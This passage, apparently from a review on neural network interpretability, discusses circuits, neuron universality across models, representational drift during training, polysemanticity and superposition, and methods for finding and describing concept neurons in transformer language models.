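where d_(s,l) is the vector that s adds at layer l, and e_t is the vector that t looks for in its input. The sum covers the layers between them. This is similar to multiplying weights through a bottleneck, and the result is the same for every picture.

The raw weight between two features can be large even when they are rarely active on the same picture, in which case the connection has little effect. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together. To compare the raw and adjusted weights, they chose ten features for each of 50 ImageNet classes, replaced each feature's activation with its mean and measured the classifier's accuracy.

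| Features replaced for each class | CLIP | DINO | Supervised vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Ten chosen by raw weight | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Ten chosen by how often features are active together | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Ten chosen by both | 22% | 62% | 44% |

Raw weights help identify which features matter, but they are a much better guide when combined with activity. Measuring activity requires running the model on pictures, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a network from its weights alone. The benefit of including activity is clear for CLIP and the supervised model. For DINO, which learns without labels, it is only 5 points, less than the 6-point change in accuracy from replacing random features in CLIP. The test also removes features rather than the connections between them, so it is weak evidence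 that any particular connection is real.

Chen and colleagues also trace circuits for single pictures. For a school bus, the features progress from colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid", to wheels and windows, and then to vehicles. *Zoom In* described a very similar assembly in InceptionV1, though here the parts are learned features of an imitation network instead of the classifier's own neurons.

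*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examines the parts of the curve-detector circuit using learned features that come in blocks, so that several numbers together can describe one property. A single block covered every orientation of a curve, while each neuron and each ordinary sparse autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range. The paper concludes that the neurons and the autoencoder features are fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. The block also contained a component that repeats every 180 degrees instead of every 360, which the paper uses to explain why some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations.

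If this is right, a circuit diagram with one block for orientation would be simpler than one with ten curve neurons and would have no gaps between orientations. But an exact account of how the network uses curves would still have to include the individual neurons, because InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero in each neuron separately and the next layer has separate weights for each one.

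## Do different networks learn the same neurons?

Separately trained networks usually share only a minority of their neurons. In GPT-2, an early family of transformer language models, 1 to 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts in copies of the model trained from different random starting weights. In image classifiers, counterparts are common in the first layer and much rarer in later ones.

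Whether different networks learn the same neurons determines how far findings about one network carry over to others. If neurons recur, what Olah and colleagues learned about InceptionV1 could become part of a "periodic table of visual features" that helps with every later model. Otherwise, researchers would have to study each model from scratch. Olah and colleagues suggest that they should then concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society, and hope that these stop changing every year.

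### The universality claim

The third claim in *Zoom In* is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Few people dispute this for the first layer, where classifiers trained on photographs reliably learn Gabor filters. For later layers, Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet.

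They call this evidence anecdotal and say that these low-level detectors could be exceptions. Finding a known detector in a new network shows that the detector recurs, but not what share of the network's neurons also recur. The claim about circuits requires even more evidence, because researchers would have to find counterparts in several successive layers and show that similar weights connect them.

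Researchers can also test universality by comparing artificial networks with brains. According to Olah and colleagues, neuroscientists believe that brains contain curve detectors too. Finding a feature in artificial networks first and then in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality. High-low frequency detectors are a candidate, but the visual neurons described earlier resemble them too loosely to settle the question.

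### Pairing neurons in separately trained classifiers

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured how many neurons recur across networks. They trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and were almost equally accurate. Using the ImageNet validation images, they correlated the activations of every neuron in one network with those of every neuron in the same layer of another.

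Li and colleagues paired the neurons in two ways. The first paired each neuron with its closest match, so several neurons could share the same match. The second paired neurons one to one to maximize their total correlation. The two methods mostly agreed on neurons with a good match, but for other neurons the second often produced much worse pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six neurons for faces and another has five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

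Even when several neurons could be matched to the same partner, only 83 percent of neurons in the first convolutional layer had a match with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 63 percent in the second layer, 37 percent in the third, 8 percent in the fourth and 25 percent in the fifth. Network Dissection's raters accepted the most object labels in the fourth and fifth layers of a scene-trained AlexNet, so the neurons that people find easiest to name may be among the least likely to recur in other networks.

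However, a cut-off of 0.5 can miss real counterparts. Suppose two neurons both detect dogs, but half of the variance in each comes from unrelated noise. Their correlation would be exactly 0.5, so they would narrowly fail to count as a match.

Two networks may also learn the same feature but spread it across their neurons differently. Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the neurons in another network, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, about five neurons gave a good compromise between accuracy and the number of neurons used. In the second, two or three neurons did almost as well as all of them. They conclude that networks learn the same small groups of directions but divide them among neurons differently. The evidence is strongest in the first layer. In the second, even the sum of all the neurons had an error of 0.37, compared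 with 0.51 under the strongest penalty, which should have removed nearly all the weights. Predictions in later layers were worse still.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector in one network and a sophisticated dog-body detector in another. Suppose dogs fill 2 percent of the positions in a set of pictures, and other furry things, such as cats and rugs, fill another 0.5 percent. If one neuron is on exactly where there is fur and the other exactly where there is a dog, their correlation is 0.89. If the other furry things fill 6 percent instead, the correlation falls to 0.48, although neither neuron has changed.

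The result therefore depends on the pictures, and ImageNet is a poor choice for telling these two neurons apart because it has so many breeds of dog. It is better to establish what each neuron detects before comparing them, for instance by using pictures of fur without dogs. Few comparisons do this, because it takes far longer than computing correlations.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five models with different random starting weights. The models had the same architecture and training data, which should make matches more likely. The researchers ran 100 million tokens of text through each model and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

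With so many candidates, almost any neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere. To allow for this, the researchers also matched each neuron against random mixtures of the other models' neurons, much like the rotated units in the AlexNet experiment. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models m:

excess_i = mean over m of (max over j of ρ(x_i, x_j^(m)) − max over j of ρ(x_i, r_j^(m)))

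Here x_j^(m) is a neuron of model m and r_j^(m) is a random mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and its baseline is 0.2, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say that no threshold is principled. By this definition, 1.23 percent of neurons were universal in GPT2-medium, 4.16 percent in GPT2-small, and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

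A neuron that had a match in one other model usually had a match in all four. Among the universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed in correlation by only about 0.1 on average. Ranking neurons by maximum or minimum correlation, as in the translation study, would therefore probably select similar sets of neurons here.

Universal neurons are inactive most of the time but occasionally reach very high values, as expected if each one detects one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families.

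| Family | What activates the neurons |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word; the most common family |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it; found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text, whatever the token is |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms |
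| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Japan |

The researchers also inferred some neurons' roles from their output weights, which show how much a neuron raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons acted on recognisable groups of tokens. One raised the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowered the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Neurons that lower scores are most common at the end of the network. Oddly, they are active more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think that neurons that raise a group's scores and neurons that lower them combine to give a more reliable estimate than any one neuron could.

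A neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium had large output weights but hardly changed any token's score directly. Forcing it to higher values made the model less certain of its predictions but mostly preserved the ranking of the tokens. This happens because the model rescales each token's vector to a standard size before computing the scores. The neuron adds a large component that contributes little to the scores directly, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. Such a neuron has a clear function but doesn't correspond to an obvious concept in the text.

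Many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same model. In one case, 105 neurons responded to the start of the text. Few of these duplicates have the same weights, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they may respond to the same frequent feature but to different rare ones. Counterparts in different models could differ in the same way, and this would barely lower the correlation between them, because rare features contribute little to it.

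Gurnee and colleagues take the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. The small share is weaker evidence against universal features, since two models could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons.

### Rosetta neurons

Some neurons recur even in networks with different architectures and tasks. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight vision networks, including an ImageNet classifier, a version of CLIP and three GANs. The researchers generated 1,600 images with a GAN, ran them through the other networks, and correlated those networks' feature maps with the GAN's. They kept a pair of neurons if each was among the other's five closest matches. They selected the GAN neurons that had partners in all the other networks, and grouped near duplicates.

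About 50 concepts typically remained, which is few for networks with thousands of neurons each. In pictures of the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, these concepts included the fish, the person's head and hands, and skin tone. The method needs no labels, so it can find concepts that Broden lacks.

Two neurons can be each other's closest match without being highly correlated, so this criterion is looser than Gurnee and colleagues' threshold. But including a GAN partly addresses the fur problem. The researchers searched for GAN pictures in which a chosen neuron had the same feature map as its partner had on a photograph. These pictures showed that one pair, which could have stood for either hats or the colour red, stood for the colour.

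Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of the method to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. Each neuron had to be the other's single closest match. The number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons x as

R = c · x^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the network falls by 60 percent. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size, so the larger choice of partners does not explain the trend.

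The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the others remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition between features for a limited number of neurons. In every network, each of the most useful features has a neuron that represents almost nothing else, whereas less useful features share neurons in ways that differ between networks. On this account, a catalogue of shared neurons would become longer and clearer as models grow, but would describe a smaller and smaller fraction of each model.

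The falling share may partly explain why GPT2-medium had fewer universal neurons than GPT2-small. It can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT2-small in size but had as few universal neurons as GPT2-medium.

### Do neurons keep their roles during training?

A neuron's role can also change as a single model trains, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports considerable stability in five GPT-2 models trained from scratch. Universal neurons appeared early in training, and over 80 percent were still universal at later checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Ablating universal neurons significantly increased the model's error.

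*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found much less stability in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. The study covers 169 elements of Python at 35 checkpoints, over two trillion tokens of training. To identify the carriers of the "for" loop, Wilam compared each neuron's mean activation on the word "for" in a loop with its mean on the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. The carriers are the 5 percent of neurons with the largest differences, or 7,373 neurons.

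The choice of example programs affects which neurons are listed. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) drew the examples twice, and the two lists shared about 84 percent of their neurons. Because redrawing the examples alone changes about 16 percent of the list, only larger changes count as real.

For 16 of the elements, the grammar partly or wholly determines a later token, such as the colon after the opening of a loop. The model's error on these tokens had mostly stopped falling after 4 percent of training, but the carriers of all 169 elements were still changing at the last checkpoint. Late in training, the share of carriers replaced over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was 30 percentage points above the level expected from redrawing the examples. When the neurons behind an animal's behaviour change but the behaviour stays the same, neuroscientists call it representational drift.

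Ablation showed that the function had moved too. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the error by 0.40 nats more than removing the same number of random neurons. That extra error is equivalent to cutting the correct token's probability by about a third. Removing the neurons that had been carriers 4 percent of the way through training raised the error by only 0.14 nats more than random removal, a difference that could be due to chance.

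The neurons don't change at random, though. Of those that left a list, 57 percent later returned to it, compared with 17 percent of similar neurons that were off the list at the same time. Wilam suggests that many sets of neurons can do the same job, and that training keeps moving the model from one set to another. The study covers one training run of one model, so it can't rule out other causes.

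The two results may be compatible because they concern different neurons. Universal neurons are a small group that stands out in several models. Wilam's lists are long and overlap heavily, so many of the neurons on them respond to several elements of Python. Shortening the lists to the top 1 percent did not stop the change, but still left almost 1,500 neurons for each element.

Other research that Wilam cites found both stability and change in which neurons do a job during training. Yao and colleagues (2026) found that the number of neurons involved in subject-verb agreement fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then kept their role. Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of a 7-billion-parameter model by importance for a set of facts, and the top 1 percent overlapped by at most 10.2 percent between distant checkpoints. Following only the most selective neuron for each Python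 element through Wilam's 35 checkpoints would show whether concept neurons in the narrow sense drift as well.

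## Why do some neurons respond to several unrelated things?

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things like this are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Very small networks demonstrably do this, but the evidence for large networks is less direct, and some of their polysemantic neurons may be accidents of training.

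Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to argue that a neuron responding to both cat faces and car fronts isn't detecting an overlooked property they share, such as two round shapes side by side. If it were, optimization should produce images of that property. Instead it produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say they can't totally rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they think it more likely that the network has grouped unrelated features.

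A neuron can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. The dog-head neuron responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which are two versions of one thing. Olah and colleagues call any neuron that covers several cases "multifaceted", and reserve "polysemantic" for neurons whose cases are unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest example of polysemanticity in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and notes that neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity.

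Deciding what counts as unrelated takes some judgement. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of a ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and the third to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials with marks around the edge, so the third neuron may respond to two kinds of thing rather than three.

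### Twenty-five connections behind one weight

Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Suppose 4e:55 has a positive weight to a later neuron that responds to cats and trucks. The weight might be useful because cat faces are evidence of cats, or because car fronts are evidence of trucks. But it also makes cat faces excite a neuron that signals trucks, which doesn't help the classifier. The weight alone doesn't show which of these connections matter.

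*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the unwanted connections that superposition creates. It describes them as a central obstacle to explaining how a network works in general, rather than why it gave a particular answer to a particular input.

### The car circuit

Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, even though it could have had a car neuron too.

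The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so difficulty telling them apart does not explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues suggest that mixing them frees neurons for more important tasks. A dog and a car activate the shared neurons in different combinations, so a later layer can distinguish them as long as the two do not appear together. We could confirm that the network does this by finding later neurons whose weights pick out the car combination and cancel the dog combination.

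### Three features in two neurons

The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). Each feature has a direction of length one, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

d_A = (1, 0), d_B = (−0.5, 0.87), d_C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. The first neuron's value changes with all three features and the second's with B and C, so both neurons are polysemantic. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the products. The total is 1 when only that feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is. A ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero.

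| Features present | The two neurons | Readout of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature present on its own is recovered perfectly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when three are present, they cancel out completely.

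How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p. Sharing neurons then gives an expected squared error, summed over the three features, of 1.5p²(1 + p). The network could instead give A and B a neuron each and always guess p for C, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). If p is 0.01, sharing has an error of 0.00015 and separate neurons have an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as much. If p is 0.5, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. The errors are equal at p = 1/3.

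If the three features never occur together, sharing a neuron causes no interference. Cars and dogs nearly meet this condition, because they rarely occupy the same part of a picture. Cat faces and cat legs often appear in the same picture, but usually at different positions, so they may interfere less than expected.

A larger layer, with 500 neurons, has only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two random directions in such a layer typically have a dot product of about 1/√500, or 0.045, so one active feature barely changes the readout of another. But if 100 features are active at once, their combined effect on the readout is typically about 0.45.

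### Toy Models of Superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds arrangements like this. They used artificial data in which the features were known. Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the features into a smaller number of neurons and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

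Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features add more to this sum.

In one experiment, the network had five neurons for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in superposition, beginning with the less important ones. With five features and two neurons, it stored two features when the data were dense. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five, in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never used superposition, because nothing removed the unwanted negative values.

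The changes between these arrangements were abrupt. With two features and one neuron, for instance, the network can store only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), only the second (W = [0, 1]), or both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). As the features' sparsity or relative importance varied, the best solution jumped from one of these to another.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

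D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one. In the three-feature example, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, as expected when three features share two neurons equally. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the values also tended towards a few such fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/3 for triangles. The researchers suspect that this regular geometry is at least partly specific to their model.

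These results show that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons, but they don't directly concern polysemantic neurons. The middle layer has no ReLU, so nothing makes features line up with individual neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, features tended to line up with neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when features were dense, and more neurons became polysemantic as features became sparser. The same layer often contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

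Another version had to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons, and it also used superposition. So a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Many neurons in this version had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron would seem to have a single meaning to anyone who looked only at its strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18.

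As superposition formed, the toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs. This makes sense because an attacker can alter one feature slightly by making small changes to many others that overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial images in practice, since such images have other good explanations.

### How far the toy results carry

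Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to show superposition too, and to mix polysemantic neurons with neurons that have one meaning. They are much less sure about the geometry. Two observations fit their account. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer distinguishes between uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each use is rare.

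The account fits existing observations, but that is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Researchers also can't check it directly, because nobody has a list of a real network's true features, let alone their sparsity and importance. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

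Factors other than sparsity and importance also affect how a model stores features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar models on 1,000 features of varying frequency. The models represented the more frequent features better, and most feature directions had a length near one or near zero, meaning that the models either stored a feature or ignored it. The degree of superposition also varied with weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, so two networks trained on the same data could have different amounts of superposition.

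### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has at least as many neurons as features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on how this happens. The random starting weights can draw several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours few active neurons can keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

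Such collisions are more likely than they may seem. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron. About five pairs will therefore share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons remain unused.

A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things because the network's features don't align with individual neurons. In the rotated AlexNet layer, for example, the units were mixtures of features even though the rotation had added no new ones.

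The review concludes that polysemantic responses alone do not show what causes them. Recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons would be stronger evidence of superposition, and researchers have tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. Another test could check which features share neurons. In the toy models, features that never occurred together tended to share, while features that occurred together tended to get directions at right angles. Accidental collisions in the simple case above would not depend on which features occur together. The car circuit fits superposition somewhat better than accident, because a collision explains why one neuron has several features but not why one feature is spread over several neurons.

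If polysemantic neurons are accidents, a better training method might remove them without adding neurons or losing features. If they result from superposition, a network without them would need more neurons or have to represent fewer features.

### Attempts to train polysemantic neurons away

In the toy models, a penalty on the total activation of the middle layer removed superposition, but the network then made larger errors. For language models, Elhage and colleagues changed the non-linear function in the MLP layers. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), multiplies each neuron's value by its share of the layer's exponentials:

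SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

A layer with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature therefore weakens much more if it is spread over many neurons than if it is concentrated in one.

People examined neurons without knowing which model each one came from. They could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron for 60 percent of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. Having a clear hypothesis is a much lower standard than passing the seven tests used on the curve detectors, so some of these neurons may still respond to other things.

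With SoLU alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. This would be expected if superposition had helped the models, but a new non-linear function could also reduce performance for other reasons. Adding a step that rescales the layer's activations to a standard size restored the performance and kept the gain in interpretability. But the rescaling also enlarges features that SoLU has shrunk, so superposition may survive in small activations that are easy to overlook. Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of this. They still consider SoLU an improvement because it lets people understand more neurons, but it may make the remaining features harder to find.

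In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they later suggested another approach, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token. Superposition saves neurons, but the main constraint on running a network is computation, and this design allows many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Such a model should therefore have less need for superposition. The researchers offered this as a possibility and had not shown it in a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists later methods that make a model's features, weights or attention sparse during training.

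### How common are they?

No single percentage reliably describes how many neurons respond to several unrelated things, because the result depends on which activations researchers examine and what they count as one concept. For instance, the earlier estimates for image classifiers were far higher when researchers examined all activations than when they examined only the strongest.

Recent measures of polysemanticity use a second network instead of human judgement. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses one to turn the examples that best represent a neuron's concept into vectors, so that similar examples get similar vectors. It then divides the vectors into two clusters and adds up each cluster. The more the two sums differ in direction, the more polysemantic the neuron is by this measure.

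*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also looks for clusters in the image patches that most activate a neuron. Among the neurons in a late layer that scored highest on its index, nearly all that could be divided into clusters had two or three. Channel 1680 had two, with 54 and 44 percent of its patches, while channel 1721 responded consistently to dog faces. These results describe neurons selected for high scores, so they don't show how common such neurons are in the layer. How different the clusters seemed in meaning also depended on which version of CLIP was used to compare them.

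*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in a language model as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30 percent for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the lists of most active neurons for favourable and unfavourable film reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent expected by chance. But both classes are film reviews in English, so a neuron that responds to films, or to a common word, would be on both lists without responding to unrelated things.

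Shared words cause a similar problem. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about rivers and about money seems to represent two concepts, but it may be responding only to the word. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), earlier studies of polysemantic neurons had not checked whether the inputs that activate them share a word form. The number of concepts also depends on how broadly they are defined. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the concept is mammals, but two if each species is a separate concept.

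Barez and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which a neuron is polysemantic if it has large activations for two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. Overlap between the lists of neurons active for each concept is not enough. Testing 4e:55 this way would mean changing its activation on pictures of cats and on pictures of cars, and checking that the classifier's answers change in both cases. If the neuron's response to cars had no effect on later layers, it would not count as polysemantic by this definition, even though it responds to both.

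## How are concept neurons found, described and edited in transformer language models?

Researchers can start from a concept and search a transformer for neurons that track it, or start from a neuron and have a language model describe what activates it. Either way, the labels are often too broad and rarely show what the neuron does in the model. Editing neurons is even harder. In one model, changing the few neurons thought to be responsible for a fact produced the intended answer in about a third of attempts. A method that changes a whole layer's weights works far more reliably, but its success does not show where the model stores the fact.

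### Input patterns and output tokens

Each MLP neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream when it is active. Leaving out constant offsets, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Neuron i's activation is f(x · k_i), where x is a token's vector, k_i holds the neuron's input weights, and f is the non-linear function. The vector v_i holds the neuron's output weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call k_i a key and v_i a value. They suggest that the key matches a pattern in the text and that the value favours the tokens that usually follow this pattern.

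"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 160 randomly chosen neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each chosen neuron, the researchers collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 65 to 80 percent of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. One neuron in layer 1 was most active on text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 was most active on text about television shows. Up to layer 9, most patterns concerned wording, often just the last word. From layer 10 on, more of them concerned the topic.

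These labels are limited evidence of concept neurons. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so many of the neurons may be polysemantic. A pattern had to appear in only three of 25 examples to count, and only one person examined each neuron. Geva and colleagues did not run the same test on random directions, so the result does not show that neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

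To find which tokens a neuron favours, they multiplied v_i by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. They then checked whether the neuron's top token matched the next token in the text that activated it most. The tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004 percent for a randomly chosen token. Some neurons therefore link a pattern to its continuation. For example, a neuron in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next word in 92 percent of the 50 sentence beginnings that activated it most, including one ending in "owing in large". The early neurons may instead write information for later layers, which this test would miss.

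A single neuron rarely determines a layer's output. Between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical token, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. This can happen when many neurons' token rankings partly overlap. If three neurons rank "Paris", "Rome" and "London" first, respectively, but all rank "city" second, their sum may rank "city" first.

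In many newer models, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each activation is the product of two terms, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the positive and negative activations of each Llama neuron separately. One neuron had its most negative activations on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound, and its most positive ones on phrases such as "east coast".

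### Searching for a named concept

A sparse probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from at most k neurons. This method sets the limit on neurons directly, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had used a penalty to push most of their probe's weights to zero. With k = 1, it finds the single most informative neuron. If accuracy keeps rising as k increases, the information is spread over many neurons, but if one neuron predicts French text as well as 50 do, that neuron contains most of the information a linear classifier can use.

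In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to look for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features, such as particular two-word phrases, with small combinations of polysemantic neurons, as superposition would predict. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as the language of the text. Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but not every feature followed this trend.

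The neuron that a sparse probe selects depends on the probe's training examples. If all the French examples are news articles and all the English ones are recipes, the selected "French neuron" may respond to news rather than to French. Antverg and Belinkov's objection also applies to sparse probes, because a neuron can contain information that the model never uses.

Probe accuracy can also be too high to distinguish one model or concept from another. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam trained ordinary linear probes to tell an element of Python from the same word in another role, such as the "for" of a loop from "for" in a comment. Probes on the MLP neurons of a model with random weights reached a median accuracy of 80 percent. Probes on the residual stream had a median accuracy above 99 percent on every trained checkpoint he tested, so their accuracy could hardly show how the model's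 representation changed during training.

Wilam instead measures how strongly each neuron responds. He divides the difference between its mean activations in the two roles by its usual spread at that kind of position in a program. A neuron that rises by 0.5 and usually varies by 0.1 scores 5, while one that rises by 2 and usually varies by 10 scores 0.2. The top 5 percent of neurons for "for" in a loop and for "for" in a list comprehension (a compact way to build a list) overlapped by about a quarter. Chance would give an overlap of 5 percent, and selecting the loop neurons again with newly drawn example programs gave 87 percent. These neurons therefore respond to more than the word itself.

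The list still depends on the researcher's choices. When Wilam defined the kinds of position more coarsely, 13 to 27 percent of the listed neurons typically changed. Changing the mix of surrounding code changed the scores more than twice as much as drawing a new set of programs did. He does not claim that the listed neurons are concepts.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the description of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 pieces of text through it and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, with the activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. They then gave GPT-4 the explanation and new text without the activations, and had it predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the correlation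 between the predicted and actual activations:

score = ρ(predicted activations, actual activations)

Correlation does not test whether the neuron's activity matters to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also proposed an ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in their course notes. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and compares the damage to the model's output with the damage from using the neuron's mean:

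ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with mean activation)

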